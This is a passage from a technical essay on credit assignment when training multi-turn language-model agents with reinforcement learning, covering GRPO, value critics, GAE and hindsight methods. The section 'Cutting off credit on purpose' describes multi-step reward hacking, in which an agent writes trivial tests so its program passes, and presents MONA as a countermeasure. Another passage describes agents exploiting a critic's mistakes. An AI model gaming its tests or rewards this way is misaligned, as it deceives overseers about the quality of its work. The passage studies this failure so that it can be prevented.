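where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximizes the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. Clipping removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in one round. Because the first average runs within an attempt, each token in a 10,000-token failure carries a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token failure with the same score, so equal credit holds only within an attempt.

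The score should also apply only to text the agent wrote. A trajectory includes tool replies too, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, warns that the policy learns to imitate those replies unless they are masked. It also warns that some software silently records a zero when the checker returns no reward, so if the checker crashes, every action in that attempt is scored as a failure.

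### Why irrelevant actions cancel

Suppose checking the stock raises the chance of a correct order from 20% to 60%, and greeting the supplier does nothing. The agent does each in half of its attempts, independently of the other, so it succeeds 40% of the time. With a baseline of 0.4, a success scores +0.6 and a failure −0.4. In 1,000 attempts, about 500 include a greeting, and about 200 of those succeed and 300 fail. Their scores add up to $200 \times 0.6 - 300 \times 0.4 = 0$. The 500 attempts with a stock check contain about 300 successes and 200 failures, for a total of +100.

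The same holds in general. Among all attempts that share a history $h_t$ and an action $a_t$, the average final score is the action value $Q^\pi(h_t, a_t)$. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, so we can subtract $V^\pi(h_t)$ and obtain

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{T} A^\pi(h_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

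In REINFORCE, the score of the whole attempt is an unbiased estimate of each action's advantage. Averaging over many attempts also evens out luck and hidden facts, because the agent picks its action at random given the history. GRPO's division and clipping make the result approximate. Averaging doesn't help diagnose a single attempt, because every action in it gets the same score.

### How many attempts the noise costs

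A standard sample-size formula shows how slowly the cancellation works. To compare attempts that include an action with attempts that don't, where the success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each arm of the comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

attempts. At 5% significance, an action with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. At 80% power, a real effect has an 80% chance of showing up. These choices make the squared term $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 = 7.84$. Near a 50% success rate, the bracket is about 0.5.

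| Effect on a 50% success rate | Attempts per arm | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 784 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many attempts. Zhang gives a figure of 131,000 tokens per attempt for one software benchmark, and at that rate 78,400 attempts would use about 10 billion tokens.

The calculation is best read as an estimate of how much data it takes to measure one action's effect. Training doesn't have to measure each action's effect separately. Each attempt gives information about every action in it, and a policy can improve through thousands of small updates that are only slightly more often right than wrong. An agent also rarely writes the same response twice, so what it learns about one stock check has to carry over to similar ones.

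The more steps an attempt has, the more attempts an agent needs to detect the effect of one step from the total score. In the earlier example, an agent chooses "up" for 1 point or "down" for 0 at each of several independent steps. If it sees only the total, points from the other steps add noise to its estimate of the first step's effect. Detecting that effect takes about 35 attempts for each first choice with 10 steps, and about 388 with 100. If the agent saw the points for each step, one attempt for each choice would be enough.

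When every attempt in a GRPO group succeeds, or every one fails, all the scores are zero and the group contributes nothing to training. With 16 attempts at a task the agent solves 1% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups. Very uneven success rates seem to be common. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results would be useful for GRPO training. *What Broke & Why* therefore warns developers that a training loss near zero doesn't necessarily mean learning is complete, and advises them to track the share of groups with identical rewards.

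### What outcomes can teach in principle

A noisy method might be wasting information that a better one could use. Several theorists have asked how many more attempts a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt instead of a reward after every step. If the number grows polynomially with the length of the task, that suggests outcomes contain enough information in principle, while exponential growth means that they don't.

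Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner with a fixed log of past attempts. Their method looks for a reward for each step such that the step rewards add up, as closely as possible, to the recorded totals. It is like working out the price of each item in a supermarket from receipts that show only what each customer paid in total. With enough different baskets, the totals determine the prices. If $\hat{r}$ is the fitted reward, $H$ the number of steps, $n$ the number of logged attempts and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate reward functions, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error in any policy's estimated value is at most about

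$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

$C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy under evaluation takes an action in a given state and how often the policy that produced the log does. Jia and colleagues conclude that total rewards hold enough information, so if step rewards work better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms.

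*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent gather its own data and reports a positive and a negative result. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) returns to fixed logs and calculates how much harder learning is when the logs contain only totals. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and $d$ is the number of unknown parameters.

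| Setting | Attempts with a reward per step | Attempts with only the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed log, outcome is a sum (Ren and Xie) | At least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $C H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Agent gathers data, outcome is a sum (Chen and colleagues) | Fewer by a factor of about $H$ | $C_{\text{cov}}\, d H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Two-step problem, outcome is a sum (Chen and colleagues) | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Exponential in $d$ |
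| Fixed log, one failed step fails the attempt (Ren and Xie) | One, in the example below | $2^H$ |

Ren and Xie's extra factor of $H$ comes from the same noise as in the up-or-down example. They prove that the factor is unavoidable using a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. The learner has nothing to discover about the environment, so the extra factor comes entirely from compressing $H$ rewards into one number. For a run of 64 turns, the factor would be roughly 64, which is large but far from unworkable.

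Both polynomial results depend on coverage. Suppose a log contains random choices between two actions at each of 20 independent steps, and we want to evaluate a policy that always takes the same one. The policy takes each action at most twice as often as the log does, so $C = 2$, but its complete sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one logged attempt in a million. Jia and colleagues showed that the factor of 2 is what matters, rather than the million. However, the factor stays this small only if different attempts pass through the same states. A language-model agent acts on its whole history, and if we treat each history as a separate state, two attempts that differ in their first action never reach the same state afterwards. The coverage number for the last step is then as large as the one for whole sequences, about a million here. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is very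 weak unless the learner can recognize that many histories amount to the same situation.

$C_{\text{cov}}$ plays a similar role when the agent gathers its own data. It is small if a single well-chosen set of data could cover everything that any candidate policy might do. The two-step problem falls outside the polynomial result because it has too many distinct options for any such set to cover. A learner that receives a reward for each step can still succeed by exploiting the simple form of each reward, but adding the rewards together can destroy that form.

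Suppose an agent has to find the right setting of many dials. The first reward is its closeness to the target, $x$, and the second tops the total up to 0.5 if $x$ is lower than that:

| Closeness $x$ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

An agent that sees the first reward can tell whether it is getting closer to the target, but one that sees only the total gets 0.5 almost everywhere. As the number of dials grows, the second agent's chance of finding a setting closer than 0.5 by luck falls exponentially. Chen and colleagues prove their negative result by showing that learning from totals in their two-step problem is as hard as a known search problem in which almost every setting also gets the same score.

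Ren and Xie's result is exponential because their outcome is a product, so an attempt scores 1 only if every step is right. With two options per step and random choices, only one attempt in $2^H$ succeeds, and all the others get the same score. A label for each step would reveal every correct choice after a single attempt. In the polynomial results, the outcome is a sum, so a better choice at one step raises the average total even when other steps go wrong. Agent tasks with a pass-or-fail check are often closer to the product than to the sum.

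The positive theorems also don't apply to GRPO, because they concern algorithms that search over whole families of reward and value functions. Chen and colleagues' algorithm fits both at once, and repeatedly follows its current policy for the first few steps before switching to a fixed reference policy. They show that fitting the rewards first and the values afterwards can leave the agent stuck forever in a region where it learns nothing new. Their general algorithm also requires too much computation to run efficiently, so the theorems show what information the data contain, but a practical method may extract much less of it.

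### The echo trap

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when developers apply whole-attempt scores to small agents. They trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family on four tasks:

- Bandit, a one-turn choice between options with uncertain payoffs.
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which some moves can't be undone.
- Frozen Lake, a walk across slippery ice where the agent may not move as intended.
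- WebShop, a simulated shopping website.

The model had 0.5 billion parameters in the first three tasks and 3 billion in WebShop. Each training round used 8 starting situations, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt lasted at most 5 turns and 10 actions. Training ran for 100 to 200 rounds with either GRPO or PPO, an older method that uses a critic.

In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The models reasoned about the Bandit options in varied ways early in training, but later repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that happened to earn rewards, so the model's attempts become more alike, and the next round trains on those attempts.

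The spread of rewards often fell before performance did. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban the two fell together near step 10, so the drop in spread gave no warning. Sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates came later, and training was unlikely to recover after them.

The proposed fix, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting situations where the agent's results vary most. It also adds a critic and loosens the limits on updates that make an action more likely. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the most variable 75% of situations extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping only 50% prevented the collapse. This filtering helped GRPO less.

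The experiment shows that small models can collapse when they train on their own attempts, but it gives weaker evidence that sharing credit equally across turns is the cause. Equal sharing gives a stock phrase in a successful attempt the same score as the move that solved the puzzle, and *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, argues that pass-or-fail rewards can't distinguish lucky successes from good reasoning. But models also collapsed in Bandit, which has only one turn and so no credit to divide between turns. Models trained with PPO, which uses a critic, collapsed too, though later than with GRPO in Bandit and Sokoban. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO, probably because the slippery ice makes values hard to predict.

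Later researchers have monitored the loss of variety and used filtering to counter it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with four methods for up to 400 rounds, stopping a run when the variance of rewards stayed below 10% of its early level for five consecutive rounds. It also compared unfiltered training with training on the 90% of groups whose rewards varied most, a much milder filter than StarPO-S, which keeps 25% by default. The *Deep Research* survey describes another remedy, SimpleTIR, which discards any attempt containing a void turn, where the model produces neither code to run nor a final answer. This stabilized multi-turn training.

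### Why crude credit may be enough

An agent that guesses has almost no chance of solving Ren and Xie's combination lock, but a pretrained model doesn't have to guess. A model that gets each of 64 steps right half the time will practically never complete a task. At 95% per step it succeeds in 3.8% of attempts, and at 99% in 53%. With a 3.8% success rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 46% of the time, which is enough for GRPO to start learning. This is consistent with the results on WebShop, where both GRPO and PPO improved without collapsing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's knowledge of language and its high initial rewards.

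Running more attempts averages out much of the remaining noise, and a developer can do this by adding computing power if the task runs in software and a program can check the result. The score is crude but correct, apart from flaws in the checker, while a finer score may be wrong. In one case in *What Broke & Why*, adding a naive reward for every turn lowered performance by 14 percentage points.

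AI's progress on checkable tasks is consistent with this argument. METR measures this progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, METR estimates around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

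These figures don't show how developers trained the models, since a model trained on whole-attempt scores and one trained on step scores could have the same time horizon. A time horizon also measures difficulty for humans. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people do, so a 16-hour task may involve fewer decisions to assign credit to than a person would make in 16 hours.

Some developers have described their training. DeepSeek's 2025 work on reasoning models used rule-based scores for whole answers, and Jia and colleagues cite it as a case of learning directly from outcomes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because results can be checked automatically. This suggests that checkable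 outcomes matter, but it doesn't show how finely the companies divide credit among the actions within an attempt.

Measuring progress by time horizons requires some care. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

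The case for giving every action the same score is weakest where nobody can check the result quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

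In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style time horizons with data from AI companies' own work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the benchmarks and the internal work involve different kinds of tasks, we can't tell from these ratios how much of the gap comes from training. But the internal work is closer to the shop's situation, where the agent can't repeat the same quarter 16 times and compare the results.

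## Passing credit backward through value estimates

Temporal-difference learning can score each action separately. A critic predicts the final result at every state, and an action's credit is the change in that prediction after the action.

### Learning from the next prediction

The temporal-difference error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. Nothing follows the last step, so the new prediction there is zero. The error corrects the critic through the update $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. It also serves as the credit for action $a_t$.

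Suppose a sale in the shop passes through four states and earns $100 after the last one. Every customer buys, the critic starts with predictions of zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. The table shows the critic's predictions after repeated sales:

| Sales so far | Enquiry received | Quote sent | Order placed | Goods shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| 2 | $0 | $0 | $25 | $75 |
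| 3 | $0 | $12.50 | $50 | $87.50 |
| 4 | $6.25 | $31.25 | $68.75 | $93.75 |
| 5 | $18.75 | $50 | $81.25 | $96.88 |
| 10 | $82.81 | $94.53 | $98.93 | $99.90 |

During the first sale, the predictions before and after each of the first three steps are zero, so only the last state's value changes. Each further sale extends the change back by one state. If each state has a separate value, a 64-turn task would need 64 attempts before the first turn's value changed. A neural network can learn faster because it generalizes between similar states.

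Pignatelli and colleagues explain why these updates converge. If we could average over every possible next state, each round of updates would multiply the largest prediction error by at most $\gamma$, so for $\gamma$ below 1 the predictions would approach the policy's true values.

The predictions become useful for assigning credit when outcomes vary. Suppose some customers drop out along the way, and the critic has learned that an enquiry is worth $40 on average, a sent quote $50, a placed order $80 and shipped goods $90. Shipped goods are worth $90 rather than $100 because one customer in ten returns them for a full refund.

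| Action | Value before | Value after | Credit if the customer keeps the goods | Credit if the customer returns them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a quote | $40 | $50 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Follow up by phone | $50 | $80 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Ship the goods | $80 | $90 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Send a thank-you note | $90 | $100 or $0 | +$10 | −$90 |
| Total | | | +$60 | −$40 |

The credits always add up to the outcome minus the first prediction. Scoring every action equally against a $40 baseline would give −$40 to each of the four actions in the returned sale. Temporal-difference learning gives positive credit to the first three and assigns the whole loss to the thank-you note.

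The note gets −$90 only because it was the last thing the agent did before the customer changed their mind. Over many sales, the note gets +$10 nine times in ten and −$90 once in ten, which averages to zero. In general, when the critic's values are exact, the average error after an action equals the action's advantage. A single error is the advantage plus luck, so it isn't enough to explain why one sale failed.

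### Traces and the reach of credit

Eligibility traces speed up the backward flow. Each state keeps a number $e_t(s)$ that jumps when the agent visits the state and then fades, and every new error updates all recently visited states in proportion to it:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s_t = s], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s).$$

The trace parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly each state's trace fades. With $\lambda = 0$, we get the one-step method above. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first sale in the four-state example gives the states values of $6.25, $12.50, $25 and $50. With $\lambda = 1$, that sale moves all four values to $50.

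John Schulman and colleagues applied the same fading sum to the credit of actions in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Their estimate, usually shortened to GAE, is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

In the returned sale, the choice of $\lambda$ changes the credits considerably:

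| Action | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a quote | +$10 | +$16.25 | −$40 |
| Follow up by phone | +$30 | +$12.50 | −$50 |
| Ship the goods | +$10 | −$35 | −$80 |
| Send a thank-you note | −$90 | −$90 | −$90 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and each action gets the actual outcome minus the value of the state where the agent took it. This estimate is right on average even if the critic is poor, but it has high variance because each action's credit includes all the luck that came later. With $\lambda = 0$, most of that luck disappears, but any error by the critic becomes an error in the credit. If the critic wrongly values a placed order at $50 instead of $80, the phone call gets no credit and shipping the goods gets $40. Averaging over more sales won't remove this error unless the critic improves. The choice of $\lambda$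 trades this bias against the variance.

### How delay erases credit

Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ shrink credit exponentially with delay. A discount of 0.99 per step reduces the value of a reward 1,000 steps away to $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$ of its original value, so an agent with this discount would prefer $1 now to $23,000 then. With a trace decay of 0.95 per step, an action gets credit for only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ of a surprise that arrives 100 steps later.

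Discounting changes the agent's goal, so the agent would neglect distant profits even with a perfect critic. The trace only weakens the direct link between an action and a later surprise, and a good critic can make up for that. Suppose the shop's agent signs a supply contract that will save $1,000 over the quarter. If the critic values the contract correctly, its prediction rises by $1,000 when the agent signs, and the signing gets full credit immediately. If it doesn't, the savings appear later as a series of surprises. A $1,000 surprise 100 steps after the signing would add about $6 to the signing's credit, while the action just before the surprise would get the full $1,000.

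Setting both parameters to 1 removes the decay but brings back the noise of whole-attempt scores. Using fewer, larger steps, such as turns instead of tokens, also reduces the decay. In the software benchmark with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, a discount of 0.99 per turn leaves the first turn with about 53% of the final reward, while the same discount per token would leave the first token with about $10^{-572}$ of it.

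### Critics for whole turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this approach to language-model agents. Its critic estimated the value of each whole message, and a separate update used those estimates to train the choice of tokens within the message.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, made a similar change to PPO, the older critic-based method. Standard PPO treats each token as an action. Within a response the next state is the old one plus a single token, but between responses it gains a whole block of text from the environment. Li and colleagues argue that this mixture makes values harder to learn. Their version treats the full history before a response as the state and the whole response as the action. They compared the average reward it reached with those of token-level PPO and GRPO:

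| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The clearest benefit of the critics is that training didn't collapse. Turn-PPO's further gain is large in Sokoban and small in WebShop. Finer credit may not explain all of that gain, because Turn-PPO also clips whole responses at once and so discards many more of the updates that would change the policy sharply.

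Token-level PPO needed $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ to train at all, while Turn-PPO did best with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. Turn-PPO's values suit short tasks. With them, about 35% of a surprise at the end of a ten-turn attempt reaches the first turn, but less than 0.1% would reach back 64 turns.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used value estimates mainly to guide an agent while it works. Its model estimates, after each step, how likely the attempt is to succeed (promise) and how much that likelihood has changed since the previous step (progress). It learned both from the agent's own attempts, using GAE. During a task, the agent kept the eight most promising partial attempts and tried eight continuations of each. The table compares this search with the same search guided by two simpler scorers, and with an agent that had trained on its own successes and did not search. All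 the agents used a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Task | No search | Scorer trained on final outcomes | Scorer that copies the final reward to each step | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 64.5 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items from recipes) | 36.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

A common alternative is to estimate each step's value by rerunning the agent from that step many times. In WebShop, this method used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM's and led to a lower success rate (70.5%). But Xi and colleagues' measure of progress equals the advantage only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, as it does in these three simulations. With real customers, the measure would count a lucky reply as the agent's progress.

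*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes a different system, also called AgentPRM. It estimates the value of an action in a given state by averaging the outcomes of all attempts in which the agent took that action in that state. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, three rounds of training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%.

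Choudhury also found that an agent can learn to exploit a critic's mistakes. When one training run continued past 400 steps, the critic's scores kept rising while the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. The agent had drifted away from the attempts used to train the critic, and its new actions received high scores but did not work well. Retraining the critic on fresh attempts reduced the problem. Detecting the problem required measuring real success, which is easy in a text game but much slower in a shop.

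### Why critics fell out of use and came back

Many developers of language models replaced critics with GRPO. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a critic is usually a second copy of the model, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training and adds computation. It can also make training unstable, because a poor critic assigns credit badly and its predictions become outdated once the policy changes.

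The start of training is particularly difficult. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured a new critic's explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G} - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G})},$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the return that the critic tries to predict. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On mathematics problems where the agent could run Python code, the critic scored about −5 when policy training began. It reached 0 after about 36 steps and 0.4 after 200.

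The critic-trained model did better relative to GRPO as its critic improved. Bai and colleagues compared training a 4-billion-parameter model with a critic to training it with GRPO, using three years of a mathematics competition as the test. When the model could use Python, the critic-trained version was 6.0 percentage points behind after 100 training steps and 1.4 points ahead after 500. When the model had to answer in a single response, GRPO led by 9.9 points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 500. This fits the idea that critics help more when an attempt has several turns, although the final gaps are small.

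Hou and colleagues returned to critics partly because GRPO needs a group of attempts at each task. Agents' attempts vary greatly in length, and GRPO can't use a finished attempt until the slowest one in its group is done. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and trains on it immediately. SAO first trains the critic extensively on its own, then updates it twice for each policy update. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO solved 29.8% of the issues, against 27.0% for GRPO with the same protection against unstable updates and 23.0% for the original model. The developers of the open 750-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 used SAO in its training.

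This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of finer credit. With the same number of attempts, SAO used eight times as many different tasks per update as GRPO. A critic also provides a better baseline, which would reduce noise even if every action in an attempt received the same credit. To test the baseline's importance, Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards for the same task, and accuracy on one mathematics competition fell from 97.3% to 79.8%.

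Researchers also disagree about the right size of a step. Hou and colleagues found that token-level values beat turn-level ones on mathematics with Python, by 89.8% to 87.3% at best, while Li and colleagues found the reverse on WebShop and Sokoban. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combined the two. Their critic predicts a value for each turn and for each token, and the credit of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

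$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \bar{A}^{\text{tok}}_k\big),$$

where $\bar{A}^{\text{tok}}_k$ is the average token credit in the turn, and $\alpha$ here sets the weight of the token-level differences. The turn's credit therefore sets the overall level, and the token values only move credit around within the turn. In one test on WebShop, this rule reached a success rate of 72.8%, against 67.4% with token credit alone, 59.8% with turn credit alone and 55.0% when the researchers simply added the two.

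In Sokoban with a reward only at the end, agents trained with VETTA solved 84.9% of puzzles, compared with 78.1% for Turn-PPO, 35.4% for token-level PPO and 28.7% for GRPO. On WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA's 76.0% was barely above the 75.2% of GiGPO, a method without a critic that compares actions taken in the same state. The reported error bars cover repeated tests of each trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

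VETTA also weakens the objection that critics require too much computation. On WebShop and ALFWorld, its critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. This cut the critic's computing time per training step from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds on WebShop and from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds on ALFWorld, and success rates were higher than with the full critic. So researchers are using critics again in 2026, at least for training agents over many turns, and the critics no longer have to be as large as the model they help train.

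### When different situations look the same

A critic assigns the same value to situations that have identical inputs. Suppose the shop's agent checks a new supplier's accounts before signing half of its contracts. Suppliers that pass the check deliver, and the shop earns $100. Unchecked suppliers fail, and the shop earns nothing. To save space, the agent's software then shortens its record to "contract signed". The critic values that state at $50 whether or not the agent checked, which is also the value before the agent decides whether to check.

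| What the agent did | True credit | Credit with $\lambda = 0$ | Credit with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the accounts | +$50 | $0 | +$50 |
| Skipped the check | −$50 | $0 | −$50 |

With $\lambda = 0$, attempts that skipped the check share the credit for the value it created, because both kinds of attempt lead to a state with the same average. The difference appears only when the supplier delivers or fails, and the prediction error is then credited to whatever the agent did just before. More data won't fix this, since $50 is the correct average for the shortened record. With $\lambda = 1$, credit bypasses the faulty value and is right on average, but it includes all the noise of the intervening steps. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the check would get only about 30 cents of credit if 100 steps separated it from the result.

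Keeping the full record would solve this problem, because the critic's input would include whether the agent had checked. It wouldn't help with facts that were never in the record, such as a rival's plans. The critic can still give correct average credit for actions chosen without knowledge of those facts, but a single change in value may reflect a newly revealed fact. Hou and colleagues skip text from the environment when they calculate credit, to keep its randomness out, but the next prediction still depends on what that text revealed. If a customer writes that a rival has closed, the rise in value is credited to the agent's previous message.

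### Cutting off credit on purpose

Accurate credit can also be harmful if the reward is flawed. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning 1 point if the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and always passes with trivial ones. Temporal-difference learning correctly credits trivial tests with 0.4 more points on average, so the agent learns to write them. This is multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later reward that the designers didn't intend to give.

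Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent later rewards from flowing back to earlier actions. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to maximize the sum of future rewards, while a MONA agent learns to maximize, at each step,

$$r_t + F(s_t, a_t),$$

where $F$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. A critic would also supply a forecast, but it would learn from the agent's results that trivial tests pay off. The overseer judges the tests before the agent writes the program. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1, the agent learns to write thorough tests, however easily it could pass the trivial ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments in a grid world, a test-driven programming task and a loan application task, and concluded that the method can mitigate multi-step reward hacking.

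The same restriction can reduce performance, because the agent can't learn any long-term strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee, even if the strategy is harmless and profitable. Suppose a new supplier would save the shop $500 over two months, but the overseer expects no savings. An ordinary agent could learn from the results that the switch was worthwhile, but a MONA agent would get no credit for it however often it worked. If the overseer overrates a supplier, the later losses won't correct the agent either. Performance suffers little when the overseer forecasts well, and most on tasks where the agent could have discovered something the overseer doesn't know. MONA also doesn't stop the agent from exploiting flaws in the immediate reward or choosing actions that merely look good to the overseer.

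## Reassigning credit once the outcome is known

Once an attempt is over, hindsight methods use what happened after each action to revise its credit. A critic, by contrast, estimates an action's value from what the agent has seen up to that point. Suppose the shop's agent changed supplier in week two and a rival closed in week nine. The critic's estimate in week two could not take the closure into account, but someone looking back over the quarter can.

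### Moving a late reward to earlier steps

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to forecast an attempt's final return after every step, then credits each step with the change in the forecast. Temporal-difference learning also credits changes in a prediction, but it passes a result back to earlier steps only gradually, whereas RUDDER's network learns directly from the returns of finished attempts.

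Suppose the network expects a quarterly profit of $10,000 at the start, and the actual profit is $10,800:

| Step | Forecast afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a supply contract | $10,600 | +$600 |
| Correct a typo | $10,600 | $0 |
| Run adverts | $10,650 | +$50 |
| Correction at the end | $10,800 (actual) | +$150 |

The agent then trains on these credits as if they were immediate rewards. The correction makes the credits and the opening forecast add up to the real profit, so the best policy stays the same even if the forecasts are poor. If the forecasts are exact, later credits average zero, and the agent can compare actions by their immediate credit alone.

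The final state often reveals the whole return. If the network could read the shop's closing bank balance, it could predict the return without using the supply contract, and the last step would get all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore designed the network to work from the differences between consecutive steps, so that it has to retain information about the contract. As with a critic, a step's credit can still include the effect of news that the step didn't cause, such as a rival's closure.

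RUDDER did best where rewards came late. In one test, only the first two of the agent's 20 moves mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately but earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair far faster than temporal-difference methods. In another test, the agent could defuse a bomb for a late reward or run away for small immediate ones. RUDDER's lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay.

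The results on 52 Atari video games were less clear. RUDDER learned faster than PPO on 32 games and more slowly on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement was largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the score arrives well after the throw. The network processed these games in chunks of 500 frames, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can produce misleading rewards.

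### From a result back to an action

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) estimated how likely it was, given the result, that the agent had taken a particular action. This reverses the direction of a forecast, which predicts results from actions.

Suppose the shop's agent receives 100 similar enquiries and phones 20 of the customers, chosen at random:

| | Bought | Did not buy | Total |
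|---|---|---|---|
| Phoned | 15 | 5 | 20 |
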